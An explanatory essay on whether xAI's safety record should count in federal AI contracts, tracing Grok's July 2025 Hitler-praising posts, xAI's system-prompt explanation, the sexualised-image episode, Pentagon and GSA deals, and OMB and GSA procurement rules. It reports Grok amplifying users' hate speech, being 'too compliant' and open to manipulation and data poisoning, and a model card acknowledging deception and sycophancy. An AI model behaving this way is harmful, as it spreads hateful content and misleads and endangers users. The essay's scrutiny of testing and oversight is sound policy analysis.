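# Should a vendor's safety record decide federal AI contracts? The dispute over Grok

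## Grok's July 2025 outputs and the federal contracts that followed

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, an artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023 and that became part of his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026. People use it in its own app and on X, Musk's social network, where it replies in public to posts that tag it. US agencies can buy a version called Grok for Government. The dispute over whether they should is about how much a vendor's safety record should count when the government chooses AI suppliers. "Safety record" here means a vendor's past harmful outputs, its testing and disclosure, and its response to failures. Some senators and advocacy groups want that record to be a condition for winning or keeping a contract. The Trump administration sets general conditions for all AI vendors and has kept expanding Grok's use.

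On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X. On 14 July the Pentagon announced an award to xAI worth up to $200 million, and xAI unveiled Grok for Government (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had awards of the same size. The timing of the xAI award raised the question of whether a vendor's safety record should decide federal AI contracts.

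### How a federal buyer looks at a supplier's past

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which the government has been rewriting since 2025, governs most federal purchases. Before making an award, the contracting officer (the official with authority to sign the contract) must find the supplier "responsible". Part 9 of the current text, which the government publishes as *FAR Overhaul*, requires a supplier to show that it has the money, equipment and skills for the job, can meet the schedule, and has a satisfactory record of performance, integrity and business ethics. The officer must refuse the award unless there is a clear indication that the supplier is responsible.

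A contracting officer could probably consider a chatbot's public outputs, since officers may consult publications, customers and other agencies. But the responsibility standards mostly concern a firm's capacity and honesty. They cover quality assurance and "safety programs" only as controls over the goods or services under the contract, so Grok's replies to users on X would count only indirectly, perhaps as evidence that xAI's controls were weak. Outsiders would also struggle to find out whether an officer had considered those replies. Signing the contract counts as the finding of responsibility, and officers may release the information they gathered for it only under freedom-of-information rules.

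Past-performance evaluations are narrower. Agencies grade contractors on their work, and later buyers consult the grades. In *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 42*, Koses (2025) explained the overhaul's changes to buyers at the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use. Officials may now use the grades throughout a purchase, not just when choosing among bidders. The grades still cover only a contractor's actions under earlier government contracts or orders, which excludes Grok's posts on X. An officer also could not have turned xAI away just for being new, because the FAR forbids basing a favorable or unfavorable finding solely on a lack of relevant history.

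Suspension and debarment both bar a firm from new contracts across the executive branch. Suspension lasts while an investigation or legal proceeding runs, and debarment generally lasts no more than three years. The listed causes include fraud, bribery, antitrust violations, unpaid taxes and serious breach of a government contract. None of them fits a chatbot that posts hate speech, but a catch-all covers other conduct "serious or compelling" enough to put in doubt whether the firm is responsible today. A request to suspend xAI over Grok's outputs would most naturally rest on that provision. Suspension requires only "adequate evidence", while debarment on this ground requires a preponderance of the evidence.

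Even when there is cause to exclude a firm, the official in charge has discretion. For debarment, that official should consider whether the firm investigated and fixed what went wrong, and whether it has a pattern or prior history of wrongdoing. Agencies may keep existing contracts with an excluded firm unless the agency head directs otherwise, but they need a written, compelling reason to add new work.

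The overhaul did not change much of this. *Updates to FAR Contractor Qualifications, Protests, Quality Assurance, and Terminations*, a summary of the August 2025 revision by the law firm Schwabe, described the changes to Part 9 as mainly shorter and plainer wording, since statute requires much of the content. The Pentagon adopted the new Part 9 only from 17 February 2026, under DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 9*, so its July 2025 awards fell under the old rules. The new text is still formally interim. Virtually all agencies have adopted the overhaul's model texts, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, but the rules that would make Part 9 permanent were still only proposed in September 2026.

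All of this is largely irrelevant to the Pentagon's award to xAI, which appears to have been an other transaction agreement, a flexible deal outside the standard procurement rules that is meant to get new technology into trials quickly. Anthropic described its own parallel award as a two-year "prototype other transaction agreement" with a $200 million ceiling, and The Decoder reported that all four companies' awards took that form. The evidence on xAI's own paperwork is second-hand, but there is little reason to doubt it, because the same Pentagon office made all four awards with the same ceiling and Anthropic's first-hand description fits.

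Nearly everyone calls the July 2025 deal a contract, but it was not an ordinary procurement contract, so the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) did not require any Pentagon official to find xAI responsible before signing it. An official could still have considered Grok's Hitler posts. Part 9 of the FAR, which contains the responsibility requirement, does apply to civilian purchases through GSA, because GSA's standing contracts are ordinary procurement contracts.

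### What Grok posted on 8 July

Throughout that Tuesday, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and once called itself "MechaHitler", the name of a villain in an old video game. Some of the Nazi references were unprompted, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). In one widely quoted exchange, Grok named Hitler when a user asked which twentieth-century figure could best deal with posts celebrating deaths in the Texas floods.

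xAI's first public response came the same evening. The company said it was removing the "inappropriate" posts and had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X, in a statement that Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quoted. It also froze the bot's public account. Users could still talk to Grok privately, as Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* noted, so the shutdown covered the public replies and not the model behind them.

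### xAI's explanation

Late on Friday 11 July xAI apologised and gave a technical account, which Engadget reproduced at length. The company said that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July it had updated code "upstream" of the bot, meaning code that prepares the model's input. The update pulled in old instructions that xAI had meant to retire, and these changed how the bot interpreted users' posts.

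xAI looked for the cause by running ablations, which means removing one part at a time and checking whether the fault goes away. The company attributed the fault to three passages in the bot's instructions. One told the bot that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct." Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

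According to xAI, the combination led Grok to set aside its "core values" in order to be engaging. It also made Grok reinforce any leanings a user had already shown, including hate speech earlier in the same thread. In threads full of extremist remarks, the instruction to match the tone led Grok to add more when it should have refused or answered responsibly.

The faulty code was live for 16 hours, so it stopped running at about 3 p.m. Pacific time on 8 July. xAI said it saw the bad replies that morning and began investigating at once. By that account, the code kept running for at least three hours after the company knew something was wrong. xAI said it had deleted the old code and restructured the whole system to prevent further abuse, and that it would publish the new system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every user's message) on the code-sharing site GitHub.

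A buyer has some reason to trust this account, because it is specific and the outburst began within hours of the update. But it is the company's own account, and Musk also gave other explanations. On 9 July he said that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", which places more of the responsibility on users. On 12 July, the day after the apology, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative, *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, 2025). The foundation model is the large trained system underneath the bot, and xAI's statement had treated the faulty code as separate from it.

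The three passages omit another published instruction. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI had told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", Czopek (2025) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Czopek thought Grok's training, including how xAI tells it to respond, and the material it draws on had probably contributed to the July outputs.

These accounts can all be partly right. An ablation can show that a line was needed to produce the bad replies, but not that it was enough. "Reply just like a human" is a mild instruction, and a model with different training might have followed it without praising genocide. Most plausibly, the update triggered the episode and something in the model made it possible.

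If the fault lay entirely in the code that handles threads on X, a government product without that code never had the problem. If it lay partly in the model, any product xAI builds on that model, including one for the Pentagon, could have the same weakness, and deleting three passages from the X bot would not remove it. The apology and Musk's posts don't establish which is true of Grok for Government, so someone would have to test that product.

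### The incidents before and after

xAI blamed a change to Grok's instructions in July 2025, as it had in May, when the bot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. In May, xAI said that someone had modified the bot's prompt without authorisation, and it promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. Less than two months later, an update put retired instructions back into the live system. The two faults are not identical, but xAI's controls over Grok's instructions failed to prevent either one, and the second came after the company had promised to tighten those controls.

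A different kind of episode followed around the turn of 2026, when users on a huge scale posted photographs of women and girls and had Grok digitally undress them. *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of 3 million nonconsensual sexualised images over a few days, including tens of thousands depicting children. The Center extrapolated from a random sample of about 20,000 images that Grok had posted on X. It did not examine the prompts, so the figure is better read as an estimate of sexualised images than of real people undressed without consent.

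Branch is an advocate at the consumer group Public Citizen and a critic of Grok's federal use, but the official reactions in the article are on the public record. Regulators in the European Union and the United Kingdom opened investigations, Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok, and French authorities searched X's Paris offices on 3 February 2026. Under that pressure, xAI imposed partial restrictions at first and fuller ones only later. Image editing was a feature xAI had chosen to offer, and reports of "remove her clothes" requests went back to mid-2025, so a stray update does not explain the episode.

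### The deals, in order

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made the award. DefenseScoop reported that the 14 July announcement added Anthropic, Google and xAI to an effort OpenAI had already joined. The money was to pay for "agentic" workflows, in which an AI system carries out a task over several steps, but the Pentagon did not specify the missions. The $200 million was the maximum xAI could receive, not a sum it already had.

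The Pentagon had very likely chosen xAI before the Hitler posts of 8 July, since awards of this size usually take longer than a week to arrange. The six-day gap is therefore not good evidence that it decided to reward xAI after the posts, but it does show that the posts did not stop the announcement. Relations between Musk and President Trump were also poor at the time. Albon noted that Trump had threatened earlier that summer to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies.

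On the same day, xAI announced that it was on the GSA schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts from which agencies can order (Mathews, *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, 2025). The listing opened a much wider market than the Pentagon's. xAI said its products were now available to "every federal government department, agency, or office" (Axios, *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon*, 2025).

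WIRED reported in August 2025 that GSA had been preparing a government-wide deal with xAI but backed away after Grok's Hitler posts. Later that month, it reported that the White House had instructed GSA to restore Grok to its offerings. If WIRED's account is right, this is the only time in this sequence of events that Grok's safety record visibly cost xAI federal business, and the effect lasted only weeks.

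In September 2025 GSA announced a deal with xAI under OneGov, its programme of government-wide agreements with software and AI companies. The price was $0.42 per agency for a term running to March 2027, so cost gives agencies no reason to hesitate. The low price also affects scrutiny, because the FAR requires officers to check the government's contractor-integrity database only before awarding contracts above a certain value, and a 42-cent order is far below that threshold. Any serious review of the vendor therefore has to happen when GSA negotiates the underlying deal.

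By February 2026 the Department of Energy was piloting Grok to answer questions, summarise material and draft documents at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons. Branch pointed out that the department's own inventory still listed the pre-deployment testing and impact assessment as in progress. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already announced, shortly after the scandal over sexualised images broke, that Grok would run on both unclassified and classified military networks. Later in February, according to press reports, the Pentagon and xAI reached an agreement on classified systems. xAI accepted the condition of "all lawful uses", under which a vendor may not forbid any use that the law permits.

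The broadest rollout so far came on 31 August 2026, when the Pentagon added Grok for Government and a military version of ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, the portal that gives its staff access to commercial AI models. Officials had named Grok as a coming addition when they launched the portal with Google's Gemini in December 2025, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). They had also named Anthropic's Claude, which dropped out after a dispute over limits on military use. The seller's name had changed by the August rollout, when the Pentagon announced Grok for Government as a Starshield AI product. Starshield is SpaceX's brand for government customers.

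Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* that the portal is open to about 3 million workers and already had 1.7 million users. Those users had signed up when Gemini was the only model available, so the figure measures Grok's potential audience, not its use. The advertised tasks are mundane, such as market research for purchasing staff and supply-chain management for logisticians. Jamison (2026) reported in *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* that staff can also keep standing projects and reusable "playbooks" in the tool.

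Grok did have to pass one formal check before the Pentagon could use it. It is accredited at Impact Level 5, the highest authorisation the Pentagon gives to systems that handle sensitive but unclassified data. Impact Levels concern the security of the cloud environment that stores and processes the data. The accreditation is a good reason to think that a logistician's files will stay secure, but it doesn't test what the model will write in response to a hateful thread.

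## The case for vendor-neutral buying

The Trump administration responds to a record like Grok's by setting conditions for AI products and applying them to every vendor. Under this approach, called vendor-neutral buying, an agency excludes no company by name or reputation, but it can drop any supplier whose product fails the conditions. Officials have given some of the reasons for this approach in memos and testimony. A defender could add others, probably including the best one.

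### The arguments officials have made

Officials say agencies should judge whether a product suits a particular use. In October 2026 John Tenaglia, who heads contracting policy at the Pentagon, sent military buyers template language for AI contracts and said they could adapt it to the "specific context and risk level" of each purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A White House memo from December 2025 gives the example of a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, for which truthfulness probably matters more than ideological neutrality. By the same reasoning, a model might be good enough for market research but unfit to answer the public's questions about benefits, and a ban on its maker would rule out both uses.

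This is a good reason to test products, but a weaker reason to ignore vendors' records. Buyers have limited time for testing, and a vendor's past failures can help them decide what to test for.

The second official argument is that competition gets the government better products at lower cost. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) makes this argument and also warns agencies against "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor". The memo, known as M-25-22, comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that tells agencies how to buy and use AI. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal had this dependency when it launched in December 2025, because Gemini was its only model.

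Competition requires several suppliers, but no particular one. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all sell to civilian agencies, and in October 2026 GSA expanded its Anthropic deal with a 40% discount on usage and no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Civilian agencies could drop Grok and still have competing suppliers. The competition argument for keeping Grok is stronger at the Pentagon, where Anthropic is no longer a supplier.

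Officials also say breaking the conditions carries serious penalties. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful or inaccurate model are "pretty harsh". Hickok (2026) quoted this testimony in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* and replied that the administration had yet to impose any such repercussions.

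### What a defender could add

A test of reputation might favour established contractors, which have compliance departments and long histories of government work. It might also favour companies that sell mainly to businesses, because their failures may be just as bad as those of a public chatbot but are less likely to be seen. If buyers counted known incidents, they would reward the less visible company and give every vendor a reason to disclose less. The concern about favouring incumbents is weaker for xAI, since it belongs to SpaceX, but discouraging disclosure would be harmful whoever the vendor was.

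A reputation test would also invite political choices, because somebody has to decide which scandals count. Grok's praise of Hitler is an easy case, but an official who could exclude xAI over it could also exclude a company whose model gave answers about race or gender that the official disliked. Officials have less room to do this when the government writes its conditions in advance and applies them to everyone. The risk of political choices is probably the strongest argument for vendor-neutral buying, although the administration is in a weak position to make it because its own conditions have political content.

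### What Biden's memo required

The Biden administration's rules for buying AI were in memo M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024). The memo set the heaviest requirements for AI that could affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had to get enough documentation from the vendor to monitor the system. They also had to consider asking about its performance across demographic groups, the sources of its training data and its known limitations.

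Agencies also had to evaluate these systems independently, using their own data and, where practicable, keeping that data from the vendor. Contracts had to allow time and access for realistic testing, and could not stop an agency from disclosing the results. As far as practicable, contracts also had to require vendors to report serious incidents within 72 hours or on a timescale suited to their severity. If an agency could not put the required safeguards in place, it had to stop using the system.

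M-24-18 set further terms for general-purpose generative AI, meaning chatbots and similar tools that an agency buys for many offices without knowing every use in advance. Vendors had to document how they trained and evaluated the model, and mark realistic images, audio and video as AI-generated. Agencies had to consider requiring protections against misuse, such as refusal of prohibited requests. These terms would have covered Grok for Government as GSA now offers it.

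Even so, M-24-18 set requirements for the product an agency was buying and did not make a vendor's reputation a condition for winning or keeping a contract. The closest it came to a shared safety record was a plan for agencies to exchange lessons, including "issues discovered in procured AI", which would not have covered Grok's posts on X. The memo also exempted AI that was part of a national security system. Critics who want xAI barred over its record are therefore asking for more than a return to Biden's rules.

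### What Trump's memos kept, dropped and added

In April 2025 OMB replaced the Biden memos with M-25-21, on using AI, and M-25-22, on buying it. The contents changed less than the White House suggested in a summary, carried by the Benton Institute's *Fact Sheet*, that described the new memos as a fundamental shift of direction.

M-25-21 combined the old rights and safety categories into one, "high-impact AI", meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as civil rights, health, safety or critical infrastructure. Agencies must still test such AI before deployment, write an impact assessment, and stop using it if they cannot adequately reduce its risks. M-25-22, which covers buying, still calls for independent evaluation, as Hickok acknowledges. Both administrations warned against dependence on one vendor. The new memos put more weight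 on speed and encourage agencies to prefer American-made AI, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Memos on AI Acquisition, Innovation*.

Rescinding M-24-18 ended the government-wide instruction to write 72-hour incident reporting into contracts. It also ended the special terms for general-purpose chatbots, which matters more for Grok. The duties for high-impact AI apply only when a model's output is the main basis for a decision about someone's rights or safety, which is not usually the case when staff use a chatbot to draft memos or research suppliers. The rescission therefore left most everyday chatbot use with few AI-specific conditions until OMB added new ones in December 2025.

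### How the Unbiased AI Principles work

The new conditions come from Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which Trump signed on 23 July 2025, fifteen days after Grok's Hitler posts. Agencies may buy a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) only if it follows two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully, prioritizing accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means not slanting answers toward "ideological dogmas". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

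OMB turned the principles into buying rules in a memo known as M-26-04. There, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to request four things from every vendor of a language model:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses
- a model, system or data card, a summary that often covers training, known risks and test scores
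- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

An agency can, but doesn't have to, ask for more if its planned use calls for it. The optional items include the model's system prompts, its content filters, the vendor's bias tests, its red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad outputs) and any changes the vendor made to satisfy a foreign government. For Grok, the system prompts would be especially useful, since xAI blamed the bot's offensive posts in July 2025 on three passages in its instructions.

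Agencies should make the relevant requirements "material" to eligibility and payment. This supports ending the contract for default if the vendor breaks the principles and then refuses to correct the fault, but not over a single terrible output. If these terms had applied to Grok's public bot in July 2025, xAI would probably have kept its contract, because it deleted the faulty code and apologised within days.

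The rules are weaker in two cases that matter for Grok. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the memo to them where practicable. The exemption covers the classified military networks on which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said Grok would run. Agencies should add the terms to existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before they use an option to extend. GSA's deal with xAI dates from September 2025, three months before the memo. An agency that ordered Grok in those months has only the weaker duty, but any order since the memo should carry the full terms.

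The disclosures required by the memo are mainly meant to show whether a model complies, but footnote 12 also lets an agency use them to compare offers, as long as its solicitation lists the relevant evaluation factors. An agency could therefore give a better score to a company that tests its model thoroughly and describes the risks frankly. Safety would then be one factor among several, and the agency would score every bidder the same way. However, the footnote covers what vendors disclose about their models, and none of the four required items is a history of past incidents.

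The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) shows that an agency can go much further. The department's buyers should include evaluation criteria for responsible AI and the ability to reduce risks, and AI systems must pass validation tests before they go into operation. If a vendor breaks the contract's neutrality and accuracy terms and does not fix the problem in time, the department can record that in the vendor's past-performance evaluation, which is a kind of safety record based only on government work.

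The department's policy does not yet cover management and operating contracts, under which private operators run national laboratories, including Lawrence Livermore. So the policy may not apply to the Grok pilot there.

### GSA's contract clause

GSA has also written an AI clause for its contracts. It published drafts in March and June 2026, and the final version took effect on 19 October as a class deviation, a change to its regulations that does not require formal rulemaking. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. Much of it is about protecting that data.

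Other terms cover the model's behaviour, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) sets out the main ones. The vendor must use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity when it answers factual questions. The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and it may suspend use of the model at any time. The vendor has seven days to report a material change that makes the model more biased or less truthful or weakens its safeguards, and 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause.

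Those deadlines would make the vendor explain itself to the agency soon after an episode like the one in July 2025, when the faulty code ran for 16 hours, but they would not prevent one. M-24-18's 72-hour term covered serious incidents and malfunctions, a broader trigger than a breach of contract.

The clause changed a good deal between drafts. The March draft named diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an "ideological dogma" that AI systems could not favour, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA’s New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) reports that the draft also licensed the government to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose".

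GSA pulled back that licence in June. It also promised vendors written notice and a chance to fix problems before termination for cause, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) noted. The final text dropped the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" and most mentions of the Unbiased AI Principles. It also capped a vendor's liability for decommissioning at 25% of the order after a termination for cause. But it removed a limit on the government's power to suspend a model, which under the June version lasted only until the vendor had dealt with performance problems.

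The terms that Will and Wiley describe do not cover a vendor's conduct before the contract. A vendor must report new violations and changes but does not have to disclose old incidents. The testing power is broad enough that an official could probably cite Grok's history as a reason to test it harder, but the terms do not require this.

### Are the principles a test of content?

Critics say conditions like these are not neutral, because they let the government judge what a model says about politics. Companies raised a practical version of this objection. In comments on the June draft, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' group, said that firms selling someone else's model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, asked GSA to withdraw the rule, Will (2026) reported in *Revised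 GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

The objection is right about the executive order, which names DEI as an example of a dogma and gives no example from the political right. That is a judgment about content, even if it applies to every vendor.

The later rules are milder. When Vought restated the neutrality principle in M-26-04, he left out the words about DEI. The principle allows built-in judgments that users can readily see, so a vendor could meet part of it through disclosure, perhaps by publishing its system prompt. The rules also require reasonable efforts at accuracy, which most buyers would want whatever their politics.

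Some of the problem remains in GSA's final clause. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, supports testing models for bias but does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She worries that officials could use the phrase to reject vendors whose content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, thinks the shorter text leaves less opportunity for political misuse, but still some. Both spoke to Will (2026) for *‘Hallelujah’*.

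The rules are vendor-neutral in form, but they do not keep politics out of buying. A defender can argue that a published condition is safer than an official's private view of a company's reputation, because every vendor can read and contest it. That seems right, but it is a weaker claim than saying the rules are neutral.

### Who checks the vendors?

Merve Hickok, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, made a different objection in Lawfare in March 2026. She supported the aim of trustworthy, unbiased AI but argued that M-26-04 lets vendors assess themselves. The memo sets no minimum level of detail for model cards, and vendors supply their own test scores. She wrote that xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. The later card acknowledged deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and political bias, but gave no meaningful detail on what the company was doing about them.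 The card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias". Complaints usually go to the vendor too, so the vendor decides how to handle problems with its own product.

The rules address part of this concern. M-26-04 supplements M-25-22, so the earlier memo's call for independent evaluation still stands. M-26-04 also requires agencies to set up their own processes for staff to report outputs that violate the principles, so complaints need not go only to the vendor. Since Hickok wrote, the Department of Energy has required testing before deployment, and GSA has reserved the right to run its own tests. The revised clause GSA proposed in June would have allowed unannounced tests against benchmarks the vendor had not seen, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026).

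But an agency that reserves the right to test a product may never use it. Hickok reported that USAi, GSA's platform for trying out AI models, had no guardrails beyond those the models' makers provided. She also pointed out that the public cannot see the results of any tests agencies have run on government versions of AI products. The case for vendor-neutral buying depends heavily on those tests, because an agency that sets aside a vendor's reputation but relies on the vendor's own account of its product has very little independent evidence.

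### xAI's case for Grok for Government

xAI's case comes mostly from what it is offering. It sells the government a separate product, at a very low price, and accepts the "all lawful uses" condition.

The most important of these points for safety is that Grok for Government is a separate product and may not share the public bot's faults. An agency could check by asking for the optional disclosures and running its own tests, so this part of xAI's case is a reason to examine the product rather than trust it.

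The 42-cent price, like the $1 price in OpenAI's earlier deal, makes it easy for agencies to try several models side by side, which helps competition. It could also lead to the dependence OMB warns about if staff build their work around Grok and the price rises when the deal ends.

Accepting all lawful uses probably counts for more with the Pentagon. The military does not want a supplier to decide which lawful missions its software may support, and xAI's terms remove that risk. That makes xAI attractive to a buyer whose priority is control over its own operations. GSA's March draft sought much the same freedom for civilian agencies. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* noted that the draft came out soon after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the all-lawful-uses condition. But that condition has no bearing on how reliably Grok behaves.

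## The case for making safety records count

Critics of Grok's federal contracts make three arguments, often in the same letter. They say a model that failed in public may also fail in government, that xAI may not have won its Pentagon award fairly, and that Grok breaks the administration's own rules. Each argument needs different evidence and supports a different remedy. Only the first, about risk, requires making a vendor's safety record a condition for a contract.

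### The risk that Grok fails again

Ten House Democrats wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 18 July 2025, four days after the Pentagon announced the award. They were Laura Friedman, Josh Gottheimer, Lois Frankel, Jamie Raskin, Brad Sherman, Seth Magaziner, Steve Cohen, Suzanne Bonamici, Sara Jacobs and Debbie Wasserman Schultz. They described the Hitler posts and graphic rape fantasies Grok had written, but most of their questions were about who controls the model. They asked whether the Pentagon had independently verified that Elon Musk could not alter Grok for Government's answers, what would stop unauthorised changes, and whether anyone had audited the system since 8 July.

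These were good questions, because two months earlier xAI had blamed Grok's "white genocide" replies on an unauthorised change to its instructions. The government version may well be a separate product, but that is less reassuring if the same company manages the instructions for both in the same way. An official can also check the answers by finding out who can change a prompt and who has to approve the change.

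Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth on 10 September 2025. In the letter, summarised in her office's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk's "Grok"* (2025), she alleged that Grok spreads misinformation and lacks customary safety filters, and asked what work xAI would do and who would answer for any failures. DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon's 'uniquely troubling' deal with Musk-owned xAI* reports that a Pentagon spokesperson said only that the department replies directly to members of Congress who write to it. It also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had added safeguards as their models approached high-risk levels for helping to make biological or chemical weapons, while xAI had not mentioned any such protections.

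On 9 February 2026 Democratic senators Chris Van Hollen, Adam Schiff, Richard Durbin, John Hickenlooper, Raphael Warnock and Jon Ossoff asked whether the Pentagon had reviewed Grok's past incidents before announcing that Grok would join its network, and whether it had compared Grok with other AI platforms. In their letter, which Senator Ossoff's office (2026) published, they also asked whether SpaceX, already a defense contractor, might gain access to the department's prompts and outputs now that it owned xAI.

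Warren (2026) wrote again on 15 March, this time about security, after press reports that Grok would run on classified systems. She pointed out that hundreds of thousands of private Grok conversations had turned up in Google results the year before. That is better evidence of how xAI handles data than the Hitler posts are. She asked for a copy of the classified deal, details of the safeguards against leaks and cyberattacks, and any test and evaluation results. She also asked what would keep Grok from contributing to mistaken targeting decisions.

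The Pentagon does not appear to have published a reply to any of these letters. It may have answered privately, as its spokesperson implied it would, but outsiders still don't know whether Grok's record played any part in its decisions.

The latest letter about Grok is partly a complaint about chatbots in general. In October 2026, House Judiciary Democrats (2026) published a letter to President Trump about reports that he had spent hours consulting Grok in the Oval Office in December 2025, including on how Venezuelans would react to the capture of President Nicolás Maduro. They call the technology manipulable and error-prone. Their example of a dangerous error is an intelligence report that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo, but they don't name Grok as the "AI chatbot" its author had relied on. Grok reportedly predicted that many Venezuelans would celebrate, which fits the letter's own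 account of how exiles in the United States reacted. *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the senior Democrats on two House committees also requested a closed-door briefing that would cover vendor contracts.

Together, the letters give the Pentagon good reasons to examine Grok closely. None of the writers had tested the government version, though some officials apparently had, so the letters do not establish that it has the public bot's faults.

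### Warnings from inside government

On 27 February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that several agencies had raised concerns about Grok before the Pentagon approved it for classified use. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's most sensitive communications, had carried out a classified review in November 2024 and found that Grok had "particular security concerns that other models" did not, according to a passage Warren quoted from the article.

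GSA officials warned that Grok was overly compliant and open to manipulation, according to Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*, which summarised the Journal's report. People who had reviewed Grok in a government setting also told the Journal that it was more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model relies on to distort its answers. Inside the Pentagon, the chief of responsible AI circulated memos about Grok's safety problems. He later stepped down, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought, according to Warren's letter.

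If these accounts are accurate, they are the critics' best evidence. Some reviewers looked at Grok in a government setting, and some compared it with rival models, which the letters to Hegseth could not do. GSA's reported complaint also matches Musk's July 2025 statement that the public bot was "too compliant to user prompts". That would suggest the weakness was in the model and not just in the code that handled threads on X.

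But outsiders know of these reviews only through unnamed sources, and they can't see what the reviewers tested, how large the differences between models were, or whether xAI later fixed the problems. The NSA's review also came months before xAI released Grok 4, one of the models in GSA's government-wide deal, so it is limited evidence about the product agencies can now order. Warren asked the Pentagon to summarise the NSA and GSA concerns and explain how it had dealt with each one, and an unclassified summary would settle much of this argument.

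The Energy Department decided to pilot Grok at Lawrence Livermore while pre-deployment testing was still listed as unfinished. OMB requires such testing for high-impact AI, so the department may have classified the pilot as high-impact, although drafting documents and answering staff questions would not usually qualify. Branch worries that summaries and drafts shape how analysts frame a problem and interpret evidence. That seems right, and it is a reason to finish testing any company's model before piloting it.

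### How xAI got its award

In her September letter, Warren also alleged that xAI might have received special treatment. A former Pentagon contracting official had said the xAI award "came out of nowhere", when the department had been considering other companies for months. Until shortly before the award, Musk had access to sensitive contracting data as a special government employee, a temporary status for outside advisers. Warren asked whether officials had discussed the contract with him during that time, and whether DOGE, the cost-cutting operation he had led, had reviewed it.

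The public evidence does not settle whether xAI was added late as a favour to Musk. The timing is odd, but the Pentagon could have had an innocent reason, such as wanting a fourth supplier. DefenseScoop found no public contracting records for any of the four deals, so outsiders cannot check when xAI entered the process or who proposed it. Musk's public quarrel with Trump that summer makes it somewhat less likely that the White House was doing him a favour in July. However, WIRED reported that the White House later told GSA to restore Grok to its offerings, which makes a favour more plausible.

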